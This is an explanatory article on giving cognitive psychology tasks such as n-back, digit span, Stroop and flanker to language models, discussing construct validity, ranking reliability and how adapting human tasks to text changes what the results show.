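# Cognitive psychology tasks as tests of language models' abilities and internal representations

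## What a cognitive task is and why it is given to language models

A cognitive task is a short, controlled exercise that psychologists use to study how people remember, pay attention, reason and decide. A participant might watch a string of letters, read a story or choose between gambles. The experimenter changes one feature of the material at a time and records how the answers change. Since the early 2020s, researchers have given text versions of these tasks to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some want to know what a model can do and how its answers differ from people's. Others want to know what the model computes to produce an answer, and use the task to decide what to look for inside it.

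### From tokens to an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. It first turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a new list for every position in the text. Inside a layer, a mechanism called attention lets the computation at one position use the lists at earlier positions, so the numbers at the last word of a question depend on the whole question. Researchers call the numbers at a given layer and position *activations*. The model uses the final layer's activations at the last position to compute a probability for every token that might come next. Software picks one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the computation runs again.

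When a model is given the text of an experiment that asks for MATCH or NO MATCH, whatever it produces next counts as its answer. Training adjusted billions of internal numbers until the model predicted text well, but nobody programmed it to do the experiment, so researchers have to work out afterwards how those numbers lead from the letters to the answer. Several quite different computations could produce the same answer.

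### One 2-back sequence

The n-back task, in its 2-back form, shows a participant letters one at a time and asks of each whether it is the same as the letter two places earlier. Take this sequence:

K T K R R K R M T M

The first two letters have nothing two places before them, so scoring starts with the third. The third, seventh and tenth letters are *targets* because each repeats the letter two places back. The fifth and sixth are *lures*, which repeat a recent letter at the wrong distance. The fifth, R, repeats the letter just before it, and the sixth, K, last appeared three places back. The fourth, eighth and ninth are ordinary non-targets. The fourth, R, and the eighth, M, are new, and the ninth, T, has not appeared since the second place.

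Psychologists use the n-back task to study working memory, which *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026) defines as the ability to hold and manipulate information in the mind. Working memory is the *construct* here, the ability or process that the test is meant to measure. Researchers can't observe a construct directly. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) gives the example of a young child's "theory of mind", a grasp of what other people think, which a researcher has to infer from the child's answer to a question about a character in a story. The n-back task is a *paradigm*, a standard experimental task with fixed conditions and a known pattern of human results.

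A participant could follow the exact rule and compare each letter with the one two places back. They could instead use a familiarity rule, answering MATCH to any letter that has appeared before, or a recency rule, answering MATCH only if the letter appeared within the last three places. Someone who misread the instructions might compare each letter with the one just before it, and someone else might answer NO MATCH every time. The table shows the answers under each rule, with a dash for NO MATCH.

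| Letter | Kind | Exact rule | Familiarity | Recency | Letter just before | Constant NO MATCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3: K | target | MATCH | MATCH | MATCH | – | – |
| 4: R | ordinary non-target | – | – | – | – | – |
| 5: R | lure | – | MATCH | MATCH | MATCH | – |
| 6: K | lure | – | MATCH | MATCH | – | – |
| 7: R | target | MATCH | MATCH | MATCH | – | – |
| 8: M | ordinary non-target | – | – | – | – | – |
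| 9: T | ordinary non-target | – | MATCH | – | – | – |
| 10: M | target | MATCH | MATCH | MATCH | – | – |
| Correct out of 8 | | 8 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The rules also differ in what a participant has to represent, and the exact rule requires the most. At the ninth letter, T, the participant has to remember the R from two places back, distinguish it from the K before it and the M after it, and then update the positions of the letters for the tenth. Judging by familiarity requires only an unordered collection of the letters so far, and judging by recency requires a similar collection from which old letters drop out. Comparing each letter with the one just before it requires remembering a single letter, and always giving the same answer requires remembering none.

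AI developers mostly compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions that yield one accuracy figure. By that measure, the familiarity rule and the constant answer are equal, with five out of eight correct. The experimenter can distinguish them by scoring each kind of letter separately. The familiarity rule finds all three targets but mistakes both lures for targets, whereas the constant answer finds no targets but mistakes no other letter for one. The recency rule is harder to detect because it gets six out of six, the same as the exact rule, if the two lures are left out of the scoring.

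So a perfect score on a 2-back test without lures would be weak evidence that the test-taker had kept the letters in order. Psychologists call this a problem of *construct validity*, the degree to which a score reflects the construct it is meant to measure. Benchmarks outside psychology have this problem too. Melanie Mitchell's *How do we know how smart AI systems are?* (2023) describes an image classifier that was good at spotting malignant skin tumours partly because it detected rulers, which were usually missing from pictures of harmless growths.

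### Four claims for the method

The argument for giving cognitive tasks to language models consists of at least four claims, and a reader can accept some without accepting the others.

Controlled contrasts let a researcher tie a change in behaviour to a cause. The fifth and ninth letters of the sequence both call for NO MATCH and have both appeared before, but they differ in how recently. If a participant answers MATCH to letters like the fifth more often than to letters like the ninth, recency is influencing the answers. A difference in behaviour between two conditions that differ in one respect is called a *condition effect*. One sequence is not enough to establish it. In a thread on testing language models, the developmental psychologist Michael Frank (2023) asked for dozens of items and dozens of responses at the bare minimum, and for a control condition that holds everything constant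 except the construct. His example was the false-belief story, in which a character believes something untrue. The usual control is a story about an out-of-date photograph, which misrepresents the world in much the same way but involves nobody's mind. This logic works for any participant, human or not, if the two conditions differ *for that participant* only in the intended respect, but a wording change that people ignore may considerably affect a model's answers.

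Established cognitive tasks usually come with data on how people err in each condition, which very few benchmark questions have. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that models, like people, answer MATCH more often to 2-back lures than to ordinary non-targets. But models wrongly accept 33 percent of the ordinary non-targets on average, against 7 percent for people, and only the human figure shows how unusual the models' error rate is. Human data cannot establish how models produce their answers, because even if the percentages had agreed, people and models might have reached them through different processes.

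Psychologists have also spent decades proposing explicit theories of how people do these tasks, precise enough to predict different answers to the same item. Each column of the table is a small theory of this kind. Exam questions rarely come with such theories, so a wrong answer on an exam gives little guidance about what went wrong. However, psychologists developed these theories with people in mind, and a model may follow a rule that nobody has thought of, in which case even the best-fitting theory is wrong.

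The most ambitious claim for these tasks is that they can help researchers find the variables a model represents internally. A theory of how someone solves a task implies that the solver represents certain things, and those things should be detectable in a model's activations if researchers have access to them. The ninth letter, T, comes after K, R and M. If a model follows the exact rule, its activations at that point should identify R as the letter two places back. If it goes by familiarity, they need only indicate that T has occurred before. The theory narrows a search among millions of numbers to a few variables. Researchers can then change the internal record of the letter two places back and see whether the answer changes. This test matters because a model's activations may contain information that doesn't affect its answer.

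### From GPT-3 to large batteries

In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2023) proposed treating a single model, OpenAI's now outdated 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, as a participant in a psychology experiment. They argued that accuracy was becoming less informative as models overtook people on standard benchmarks, and that it did not show how a model solved a problem.

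Binz and Schulz began with twelve vignettes, each describing a hypothetical situation and ending with a question. GPT-3 answered six correctly and made common human mistakes on the other six. But the vignettes came from famous experiments, so they may well have been in GPT-3's training data. The presence of test items or close variants in training data is called *contamination*. Small changes to a vignette could also make GPT-3 answer wrongly. In Wason's card selection task, one of the twelve, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the participant has to say which ones to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. GPT-3 chose A and 7, the correct answer, which most people miss. When Binz and Schulz listed the same cards as 4, 7, A and K, which doesn't affect the correct answer, it chose A and K.

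For the rest of the study, Binz and Schulz used a program to generate the problems so that GPT-3 could not have seen them before. In the horizon task, a participant chooses repeatedly between two options that give noisy rewards, and knows whether one free choice remains or six. GPT-3 did better than people, with an average regret (the reward forgone by not picking the better option) of 2.72 against 3.24. But people try the less familiar option more often when they have many choices left, because they can still use what they learn, and Binz and Schulz found no such effect in GPT-3. A benchmark that reported only the score would have missed this difference. Similarly, Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024) found in *CogBench* that two versions of one model earned the same score on a gambling task with opposite attitudes to risk.

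The two-step task that Binz and Schulz gave GPT-3 shows what a theory of process adds. A participant picks one of two spaceships, each of which usually flies to its own planet but sometimes ends up at the other, and then trades with an alien there for treasure. If a ship lands on its unusual planet and the participant receives treasure, a participant who repeats whatever brought a reward will take the same ship again. One who has a model of which ship goes where will switch, because the other ship is more likely to reach that planet. GPT-3 became less likely to repeat its choice after such a trip, which Binz and Schulz took as a sign of the deliberate, model-based strategy. People show a mixture of the two strategies. The result is suggestive but weaker than it looks, because when the task was retold as a story about a travelling musician, the drop in repetition remained but the matching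 increase after a rare trip without reward was no longer statistically significant.

GPT-3 also failed a causal reasoning task, giving the same predictions for two causal structures that require different ones. In the 2022 preprint of their paper, Binz and Schulz raised the possibility that the classic tasks might be too easy, in which case researchers would learn more about the tasks than about the model from its successes.

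Shiffrin and Mitchell (2023), in *Probing the psychology of AI models*, a commentary in the same journal, welcomed the study as a first step but noted that it did not explain why GPT-3 succeeded and failed where it did. They did not fault Binz and Schulz for this, since psychologists have run such experiments on people for more than a century and still have a long way to go. The limitation is still serious, because answers alone are often consistent with several explanations, and collecting more answers may not settle which is right.

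Frank (2023), in *Baby steps in evaluating the capacities of large language models*, proposed evaluating models with methods from developmental psychology. He asked readers to imagine meeting an alien intelligence and trying to find out whether it has our concepts and whether it understands other minds or cause and effect. Developmental psychologists, he noted, have asked these questions about children for years. A child who gives the right answer may have the concept or may be responding to something else in the scene, so researchers vary the items and then systematically vary the concept itself. Frank was interested in the abstractions behind a model's behaviour, and he offered these methods as a complement to computational analysis, which partly answers Shiffrin and Mitchell's complaint. Mitchell took up the comparison with children and animals in a 2025 NeurIPS keynote, and *On Evaluating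 Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* draws six principles for evaluators from it.

By 2026 the practice had grown from one model in one laboratory to batteries such as that of Hou and colleagues, which tested 54 models on 13 paradigms. It had also spread to Google DeepMind, where *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposed profiling AI systems on ten cognitive faculties.

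### What a human test takes for granted

In *Running cognitive evaluations* (2023), Anna Ivanova asks whether a model that passes a human test for some ability has that ability. The main objection to testing models this way is that they may not, for reasons that do not arise with people. Psychologists validated their tests on human participants, and the validation rests on assumptions about those participants. Mitchell names two of them. People cannot memorise vast quantities of text related to the test questions, and people who answer a question correctly can usually apply their understanding to a new situation. In 2023 she judged that neither assumption was yet safe for AI systems. Part of her evidence was that GPT-4, GPT-3's successor, did substantially better on a coding benchmark's problems from before 2021, when its training data ended, than on later ones.

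The 2-back task assumes that the participant can no longer see the earlier letters. A person sees each letter only briefly, so a correct answer at the seventh letter means that the person retained the fifth in some way. In the text version that Hou and colleagues use, all earlier letters and the model's earlier answers stay in the input, and the model can attend to any of them. A correct answer is then evidence that the model can find the right earlier letter and compare it with the current one, which is a real accomplishment but not obviously the one that the human test measures. Shiffrin and Mitchell remarked that GPT-3 has no working memory component. *When Working Memory May Be Just Working, Not Memory* (Beukers, Hamin and colleagues, 2023) questions the usual interpretation of the n-back task even for human participants.

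Human tests can also make a model look less able than it is. Psychologists distinguish *competence*, what a system is able to do, from *performance*, what it shows on a particular test. Infants under about nine months do not search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and Jean Piaget concluded that they do not know hidden objects still exist. Later researchers replied that the infants may know the toy is still there but be unable to coordinate the search. An *auxiliary demand* is anything a task requires besides the construct, such as the search in Piaget's test or following the instructions. A model that compares each letter with the one just before it gets four out of eight on the sequence above, but it would be wrong to attribute that score to poor memory. Hu and Lewis (2025) found that several open models had poor n-back scores at least partly because they had trouble understanding the task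 and sticking to it.

The objection is more serious for some claims than for others. It is strongest against inferring a named ability, such as working memory, from a score, because the justification for that inference comes from human studies. It also weakens the appeal to human data, though less than one might think. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found that models and people fail at different parts of the same tasks, which they could learn only by testing people too. The objection is weaker against contrasts between conditions. If a model wrongly accepts letters it has just seen, like the fifth in the sequence, more often than letters it saw long before, like the ninth, it is sensitive to recency whatever one calls the ability. The objection is also weaker against the search for internal variables, because any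 solver that follows the exact rule has to distinguish the letter two places back from its neighbours, whether it remembers that letter or looks it up.

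## Choosing the ability and the task that isolates it

An evaluator who sets out to test a model's attention first has to decide which ability the word means. It could be keeping to an instruction over many pages, ignoring a distraction or noticing a sudden change, and a model may be good at one of these and bad at another. (The attention mechanism inside a language model shares little more than the name.)

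To turn a broad term like "attention" into an experiment, an evaluator has to choose a narrower ability. In the appendix to their framework, Burnell and colleagues divide attention into capacity, selective attention and stimulus-driven attention. One part of selective attention is perceptual inhibition, the ability to ignore distracting information, which is narrow enough to suggest a specific task. In the flanker task, a participant reports which way a central arrow points while the arrows around it point the same way or the opposite way, and the evaluator measures how many more errors the conflicting arrows cause. Each narrowing excludes other parts of attention, so the result is about perceptual inhibition at most. A model that the surrounding arrows never mislead may still lose track of an instruction from fifty pages earlier.

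### DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues want to measure progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they understand as AI that can match the range of human cognitive abilities. The eight basic faculties in their taxonomy are perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and inhibition. Problem solving and social cognition are composite faculties, which combine several of the others. Working memory, unexpectedly, comes under executive functions because they see it as coordinating memory, attention and sometimes reasoning.

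The framework has five requirements for tasks. Each task should target a specific ability. Its items should be held out, or kept private, so that no system has seen the solutions. An independent third party should audit the tasks and the results. The tasks should vary in how difficult people find them, partly because some things that are easy for people are hard for AI. They should also vary in structure and format, so that trouble with a format such as multiple choice is not mistaken for poor reasoning. Only the requirement to target an ability helps much in choosing a paradigm, and it includes no method for checking whether a task measures the intended ability.

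Burnell and colleagues found useful benchmarks for problem solving, perception and world knowledge, but large gaps in the benchmarks for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. When they announced the framework in March 2026, they added executive functions to the list of gaps and offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five abilities.

The taxonomy describes what a system can accomplish, not how it does it, which is sensible for comparing systems that differ in design or whose developers keep the details secret. For the same reason, it does not divide memory into short-term and long-term stores, which are mechanisms of the human brain and may have no counterpart in a machine. But studying representations requires a hypothesis about mechanism, and a high score for working memory does not provide one. The model might keep an ordered list of recent letters, or it might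 find the right letter in the text when it needs it.

Burnell and colleagues also recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools. A system could then pass an n-back test by writing and running a short program, and the positions of the letters might never appear in the model's activations. To study representations, an evaluator has to switch the tools off, choose a model whose activations are accessible, and take a theory from another source.

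### Three candidate tests of working memory

A suitable paradigm should have two conditions that differ in one process. Its difficulty should be adjustable, because a model that gets everything right or everything wrong shows no difference between conditions. The effect should have replicated in people, so that there is a dependable result to compare the model with. At least two theories should explain the effect and disagree about something measurable. Finally, the evaluator should be able to name in advance the variables that each theory requires a solver to represent, because a model has so many activations that someone searching them without a prior hypothesis can easily find a meaningless pattern.

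Digit span is the simplest candidate. The participant sees or hears increasingly long lists of digits and repeats each one. People manage about seven digits, give or take two, according to *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026). Difficulty is easy to adjust, and the variables are clearly the digits at each position. However, *About the Distinction between Working Memory and Short-Term Memory* classes the task as a test of short-term memory because participants only have to store the digits. Repeating the list backwards adds some manipulation, so forward versus backward recall looks like the contrast to use.

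The contrast between forward and backward recall measures something different in language models than in people, because the digits stay in the model's input and forward recall only requires copying them. Hou and colleagues found that models repeated 75 percent of nine-digit lists correctly, against 33 percent for people, but reversed only 61 percent of three-digit lists, against 96 percent for people, and they do not treat these scores as estimates of working memory capacity. The task is more useful as a preliminary check, since a model that cannot copy a list of digits will fail harder tests for reasons that have little to do with working memory.

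Operation span combines storage with other work. The participant judges whether an equation such as (2 × 3) + 4 = 11 is correct, then sees a letter to remember, and after several such pairs recalls the letters in order. The rival theories are unusually explicit here. Wilhelm, Hildebrandt and Oberauer (2013), in *What is working memory capacity, and how can we measure it?*, compared three:

- On the executive-attention theory, people differ in how well they control attention in the face of distraction, so span scores should go with scores on tasks like the flanker task.
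- On the two-store theory, the equations push some letters out of a store that holds about four items, and the participant has to search for them in longer-term memory. People who are good at learning lasting associations should therefore have high spans.
- On the binding theory, working memory holds temporary links, such as the link between a letter and its place in the list, and its limit comes from interference between links. Tasks in which the links change quickly should then be especially good measures.

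Wilhelm and colleagues found that working-memory capacity in 262 adults was almost unrelated to how well they resolved conflict in tasks like the flanker task, and favoured the binding theory. They also note that tests of building new structures predict working-memory capacity even when all the information stays visible. The binding theory is therefore easier to apply to a language model than the two-store theory, because letters are not displaced from a text that the model can still read.

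A practical weakness of operation span is that a model may fail because of the arithmetic or the switching between two tasks. In Hou and colleagues' tests, models recalled 58 percent of letters in the right position, compared with 76 percent for people, but the low average came from models that could barely do the task. The 33 models that got at least half of the shortest lists right did no worse than people and, if anything, slightly better.

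The n-back task meets the criteria best. Targets and lures differ only in how far back the matching letter appeared. Raising N makes the task harder, so people's accuracy falls, and their false alarms concentrate on lures. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, found the same pattern in 15 models. The study used d′ (d-prime), which measures how well a responder tells targets from non-targets, separate from any bias towards one answer, and is 0 at chance. The models' median d′ fell from 2.57 at 1-back to 0.91 at 4-back. At 2-back, the models answered "match" to a median of 79 percent of lures one place off, but only 4 percent of other non-matches. Hou and colleagues' models accepted these other non-matches far more often, probably partly because Gong showed each model three solved sequences and used separate data to set the cut-off between "match" and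 "no match".

Two theories explain the lure errors. On the *precision* account, the model attends slightly to one side of the right letter and picks up the lure. On the *interference* account, it attends to the right letter, but the content of other letters gets mixed in before the decision. Both predict the same wrong answers, but they differ on where the model attends when it makes a mistake and whether it still has the correct information then. Gong could therefore specify the variables beforehand, mainly the letter N places back and the position of the matching letter. His results favoured interference.

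It is less certain that an n-back score measures working memory. *A task is a task is a task* (Schmiedek, Lövdén and Lindenberger, 2014) discusses a meta-analysis in which n-back scores correlated only .20 on average with scores on operation span and similar tasks. The meta-analysis concluded that researchers should not use the two kinds of task interchangeably. Schmiedek and colleagues replied that every score also reflects measurement error and the peculiarities of its task, such as the chance to answer n-back items by familiarity. When they gave nine tasks to 204 adults and modelled these influences separately, both kinds of task were valid indicators of a common working-memory factor. The n-back task is therefore still usable, but the low correlation is a good reason not to call a single n-back score "working memory", even for people. An evaluator can start looking for representations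 with n-back alone, but needs operation span or a similar task as well to make a claim about the ability.

### A dependable effect may rank models badly

The criteria so far favour effects that nearly every participant shows, which is a disadvantage when ranking participants. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, traced this problem to two meanings of "reliable". Experimenters call an effect reliable if it recurs whenever someone repeats the study, while researchers who compare individuals call a measure reliable if it ranks them in the same order each time.

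Suppose three models each take two tasks twice, with new items the second time. Each invented score below is a lure effect, the false-alarm rate on lures minus the rate on ordinary non-targets, in percentage points.

| Model | Task A, first time | Task A, second time | Task B, first time | Task B, second time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 29 | 32 | 9 | 12 |
| Q | 31 | 29 | 31 | 29 |
| R | 30 | 31 | 50 | 51 |

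On the first run, the average effect is 30 points on both tasks. On the second run, each model's score changes by the same amount on both tasks, but the order of the models reverses only on task A. An experimenter would prefer task A because every model shows almost exactly the same effect. But task A is useless for a leaderboard, because the models differ by less than the random changes in their scores.

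Hedge and colleagues measured reliability in the ranking sense with the intraclass correlation:

reliability = variance between individuals / (variance between individuals + error variance + variance between sessions)

This is about .99 for task B. It is 0 for task A, because there is no sign in the sample of stable differences between the models. The error variance is the same for both tasks.

In one set of experiments, students took seven well-known tasks twice, about three weeks apart. One was the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a printed word and do worse if the word names a different colour. A large replication project had found this effect in every attempt, yet its reliability for response times was only .60 in one sample and .66 in another. A reliability of .8 counts as excellent. The flanker effect had reliabilities of .40 and .57. People also respond faster to a large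 letter than to the small letters that make it up, and although this difference was highly robust, its reliability was 0.

Subtracting one condition from another is part of the cause. In the first sample, flanker response times had reliabilities of .74 with agreeing arrows and .66 with conflicting ones, but the difference between them had a reliability of only .40. Someone who is slow in one condition is usually slow in the other, so the subtraction removes much of the variation between people but keeps the measurement error from both conditions. Every condition effect is calculated this way, so a contrast that is excellent for studying a process can be a poor basis for a ranking.

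Poor reliability can sometimes be fixed. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* reports altered flanker and Stroop-like tasks that measured individual differences reliably in under 100 trials each. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* argues that poor reliability weakens differences between groups as well as affecting rankings of individuals. The argument would apply to a comparison of models trained in two different ways.

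Whether a task can rank models has to be checked on the models being compared. Hou and colleagues mainly used overall scores to compare models across tasks, partly because condition effects are often unreliable, and the reliability of these scores was at least .87 for 12 of their 13 tasks. But their models ranged from 0.36 billion to 141 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), which creates a wide spread in scores. A leaderboard of five leading models with similar scores may be closer to task A. Testing on more items reduces some of the error, but *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) points out that a benchmark with many observations can still be uninformative for ranking, because differences between models have to be large relative to variation from the tasks and from the software around the model. Repeating identical prompts with the randomness in the model's output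 switched off doesn't help either, because the answers will hardly change and the reliability will look almost perfect for that reason alone.

### Which abilities get measured

An evaluator also has to decide which abilities deserve a new test. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) argue that AI progresses fastest where training data and tests are plentiful. They use "dark matter" to mean brain functions that shape behaviour but are hard to infer from it, such as metacognition, cognitive flexibility and lifelong learning. To survey what researchers measure, they used a classification by Liu and colleagues that sorts abilities into three tiers: abilities AI performs at a high level, such as visual perception and language comprehension; abilities with partial progress, such as planning and working memory; and abilities AI researchers have rarely explored, such as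 inhibitory control and theory of mind.

Large brain-imaging datasets concentrate on vision and language, which are in the highest tier. The 37 benchmarks that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI reported for three models in late 2025 mostly tested the middle tier. The criticism that researchers keep measuring what AI has already mastered therefore fits the brain data much better than the benchmarks. The complaint about the benchmarks is that they seldom test the lowest tier, with exceptions such as ARC-AGI-2, where a solver has to discover unfamiliar rules.

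This second finding follows partly from how the categories are defined, since a tier defined as "rarely explored" will have few benchmarks. It also covers only developers' launch reports, and academic batteries like that of Hou and colleagues do include inhibition and false-belief tasks. Still, the list of neglected abilities overlaps heavily with DeepMind's, so an evaluator choosing where to work could reasonably start with metacognition or learning.

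Both lists take human faculties as the units to count, and these may be the wrong units for a model. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make this objection to human tests in general. Psychologists validated the tests only on people, and the trait itself may not carry over to a model, in which case the score is like a reading from a heart-rate monitor strapped to a robot arm. Sühr and colleagues ask evaluators to check *measurement invariance* before they interpret such scores:

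F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X stands for the answers, ξ for the trait, y for a level of the trait and g for the group. Among participants with the same level of the trait, the distribution of answers must not depend on the group. For example, a person and a model with equal working memory should be equally likely to mistake a lure for a target. The digit-span results seem to violate this condition, because models are better than people at repeating nine digits but worse at reversing three, and we wouldn't expect both results from a person at any single level of ability.

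Burnell and colleagues call their taxonomy a starting point. They think it likely that some aspects of human cognition will not matter for artificial systems and that such systems will have processes people lack. The taxonomy can still list what a capable system has to do without matching any division inside the model. Mineault and colleagues asked three models from late 2025 to write an app for practising simple chess endgames, and the apps often contained impossible positions, which a chess-software library could have caught. This failure is worth testing for under any taxonomy, even if newer models no longer show it. Calling it a failure of metacognition assumes that it has something in common with, for instance, a model's overconfidence about its answers, and a single task cannot establish that.

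## Adapting a human task to a language model

Researchers must turn a laboratory task into a prompt before a language model can attempt it, and this removes many details of the original procedure. In the Stroop task of one exercise study, *High-Intensity Interval Training Improves Inhibitory Control and Working Memory*, each word appeared on a screen for half a second and participants pressed one of four keys as fast as they could. A model receives the same trial as text or as a picture, has no deadline and answers in words. Psychologists' usual interpretation of a result often depends on the missing details, so anyone who adapts a task needs to know which inferences the new version no longer supports.

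### Response times

In many human tasks the main result is a delay. *Pulse Focus* (2026) analyses Stroop data that Białaszek and colleagues collected from 466 adults. On average, the adults took 114 milliseconds longer to respond when the word named a different colour from the ink. Their accuracy stayed above 95 percent, and the standardised effect on accuracy was only about a third as large as the effect on response time. Psychologists infer from the delay that people have to do extra work to stop themselves reading the word.

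Response time doesn't indicate how difficult a trial is for a language model, because the model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token whether the trial is easy or hard. Its response time depends mostly on the hardware and the length of the answer. Evaluators therefore compare accuracy instead, but the two measures aren't interchangeable, because a person who is slow on a conflicting trial has usually resolved the conflict, while a model that gives the wrong answer has not.

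In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) recorded each model's answer and the probability it assigned to the correct one. In their flanker task, six open models gave the correct answer a lower probability when the surrounding letters called for the other response, even on trials they got right. Probability can thus show a conflict that accuracy doesn't show, though there is no agreed way to convert it into a reaction time.

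Time pressure also prevents people from working through an answer step by step. For this reason, de Langis and colleagues left out reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and did not ask the other models to reason in writing. This makes sense when comparing models with people who respond quickly, but it would be strange in a study of what a system can accomplish. The 2026 version of their work, *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, did include reasoning models and found that they often did not fully compensate for weak attentional control and flexibility. For models that process images, *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (2025) states its main finding in its title. The same task may therefore give a different result when a model is allowed more computation.

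### Letters that stay in the prompt

The best-documented dispute about adaptation concerns the n-back task. In *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, Gong, Wan and Wang (2024) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model then used in ChatGPT, with several versions of the prompt, including some with feedback or written reasoning. Performance fell sharply as N rose from 1 to 3, and they concluded that the model had a working memory capacity of about three, similar to that of humans.

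A person who manages 1-back but fails at 3-back has probably lost some letters or their order. But every letter is still in a model's prompt, and the six models that de Langis and colleagues tested could repeat lists of 50 digits almost perfectly. A model that fails at 3-back must therefore have trouble finding the right letter or using it.

In *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, Gong and Zhang (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to do the n-back task. As N rose, the networks' attention spread more widely across the letters, and Gong and Zhang suggested that this might cause the decline in accuracy. Their evidence is a correlation in networks trained only on this task. Even if they are right, "capacity" would mean a limit on how well the network can look up earlier letters, and the resemblance to the human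 limit might be superficial.

### Were the models doing 2-back?

In *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, Hu and Lewis questioned whether the low-scoring models were attempting the right task. They reused Gong, Wan and Wang's 50 sequences for each N, each with 24 letters and eight targets. Each test began with another 24-letter sequence and its correct answers as a worked example.

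A model had to give the current letter and the letter N places back, and then whether they were identical or different, so Hu and Lewis could see which letter it had used for its comparison. In the sequence K T K R, a model that answers "K and T are different" at the third letter is doing 1-back.

All eight models named the right letter every time at 1-back. The table shows how often they did so on the harder versions.

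| Model | 2-back | 3-back |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 9% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 17% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 15% | 20% |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 14% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 57% | 36% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51% | 43% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 81% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99% | 93% |

Hu and Lewis then examined one model from each level of performance. They gave each model 2-back instructions and measured the probability it assigned to three sets of answers, one correct for 1-back, one for 2-back and one for 3-back. The weakest model, Qwen 1.5 14B, favoured the 1-back answers even after the worked example. Gemma 2 27B favoured the 1-back answers with the instructions alone, but the 2-back answers after the example. Llama 3.1 70B favoured the 2-back answers from the instructions alone. Hu and Lewis point out that if a person consistently gave 1-back answers, we would conclude that the person had misunderstood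 the task.

Gemma had a different problem. It started with the right task and then drifted. About halfway through the 24 letters, its 1-back answers overtook its 2-back answers. Hu and Lewis suspected that its earlier mistakes, still in the prompt, were influencing it. They replaced its first few answers with 1-back answers, and the more they replaced, the more Gemma kept giving 1-back answers. Inserting correct answers had a weaker effect.

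Hu and Lewis then tested the best model, Llama 3.1 70B, on every version up to 10-back. It named the right letter 75 percent of the time at 8-back, 66 percent at 9-back and 57 percent at 10-back. When they preceded the test with worked examples of every easier version, these figures rose to 80, 80 and 72 percent. Its scores for "identical" or "different" were higher still, at 90, 90 and 85 percent, but a model that always answered "different" would score 67 percent, because only eight of the 24 letters are targets. The probabilities Llama gave to the ready-made answers are better evidence that it understood the task. From 1-back to 9-back, it gave the highest probability to the answers for the version it had been asked to do, and the probability fell off evenly for easier and harder versions.

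Hu and Lewis also measured attention in the models' attention heads. Each layer has many heads, which are separate copies of the attention mechanism that can attend to different things. For every head, they measured how much attention went from the letter the model named to the place where that letter should have come from. The highest average was 72 percent in Qwen 2 72B and 39 percent in the much weaker Qwen 1.5 14B, and the stronger model also had a much larger share of heads with high values. But in Llama 3.1 70B, the best model, no head exceeded 9 percent. A model can therefore succeed without a strong attention pattern, and a researcher who judged the models by this pattern would have ranked Llama below a model that was right 9 percent of the time. Hu and Lewis did not alter any attention heads, so it is still unclear whether the pattern in Qwen produced its answers.

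Hu and Lewis's results undermine the inference that a low score shows a working memory capacity of three. Some low-scoring models were doing a different task, and a model of the same general type performed well far beyond 3-back. The evidence is less certain for GPT-3.5 itself. Hu and Lewis describe it as drifting from the task too, but they could analyse probabilities only in open models, so they used Gemma in its place for that analysis. Even in the model with the best task comprehension, performance declined as N increased, and an account like Gong and Zhang's could still explain that decline.

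It is also hard to separate misunderstanding from inability. Qwen 1.5 14B may have misread the instructions, or it may have failed to locate the letter two places back and used the nearest one instead. Hu and Lewis tried a format in which models recited the current letter, the letter one back and the letter two back before answering. Even the weakest models improved considerably, which suggests that they could do the task once the format spelled it out. But reciting also puts the letter the model will need next into its latest answer, where it is easier to find. Hu and Lewis included the result only for comparison, because people would not have time to recite the letters between items. Gemma's drift may well be a failure of ability, though not of storage, since psychologists would count sticking to a rule as part of executive control in a person.

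### Key presses become words

A language model can refuse a task, write an explanation or answer in the wrong format, whereas a person pressing one of two keys nearly always gives a usable response. An evaluator therefore can't count every response that isn't correct as an error on the task. Cohen and Kincaid (2026) addressed this problem for the Implicit Association Test in *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models*. People taking this test sort words into paired categories and are slower when the pairings go against their associations. Some pairings concern sensitive subjects, and a model may decline to sort the words. They required Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 to choose between fixed options, then analysed whether a model complied separately from whether it sorted the word as instructed.

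In the go/no-go task, people press a key for most items but have to hold back on a few, and they often press it before they can stop themselves. Hou and colleagues found that people responded wrongly on 21 percent of the no-go items, while the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters never did. This is not good evidence that the models have excellent self-control, because a text version of the task has no movement to restrain.

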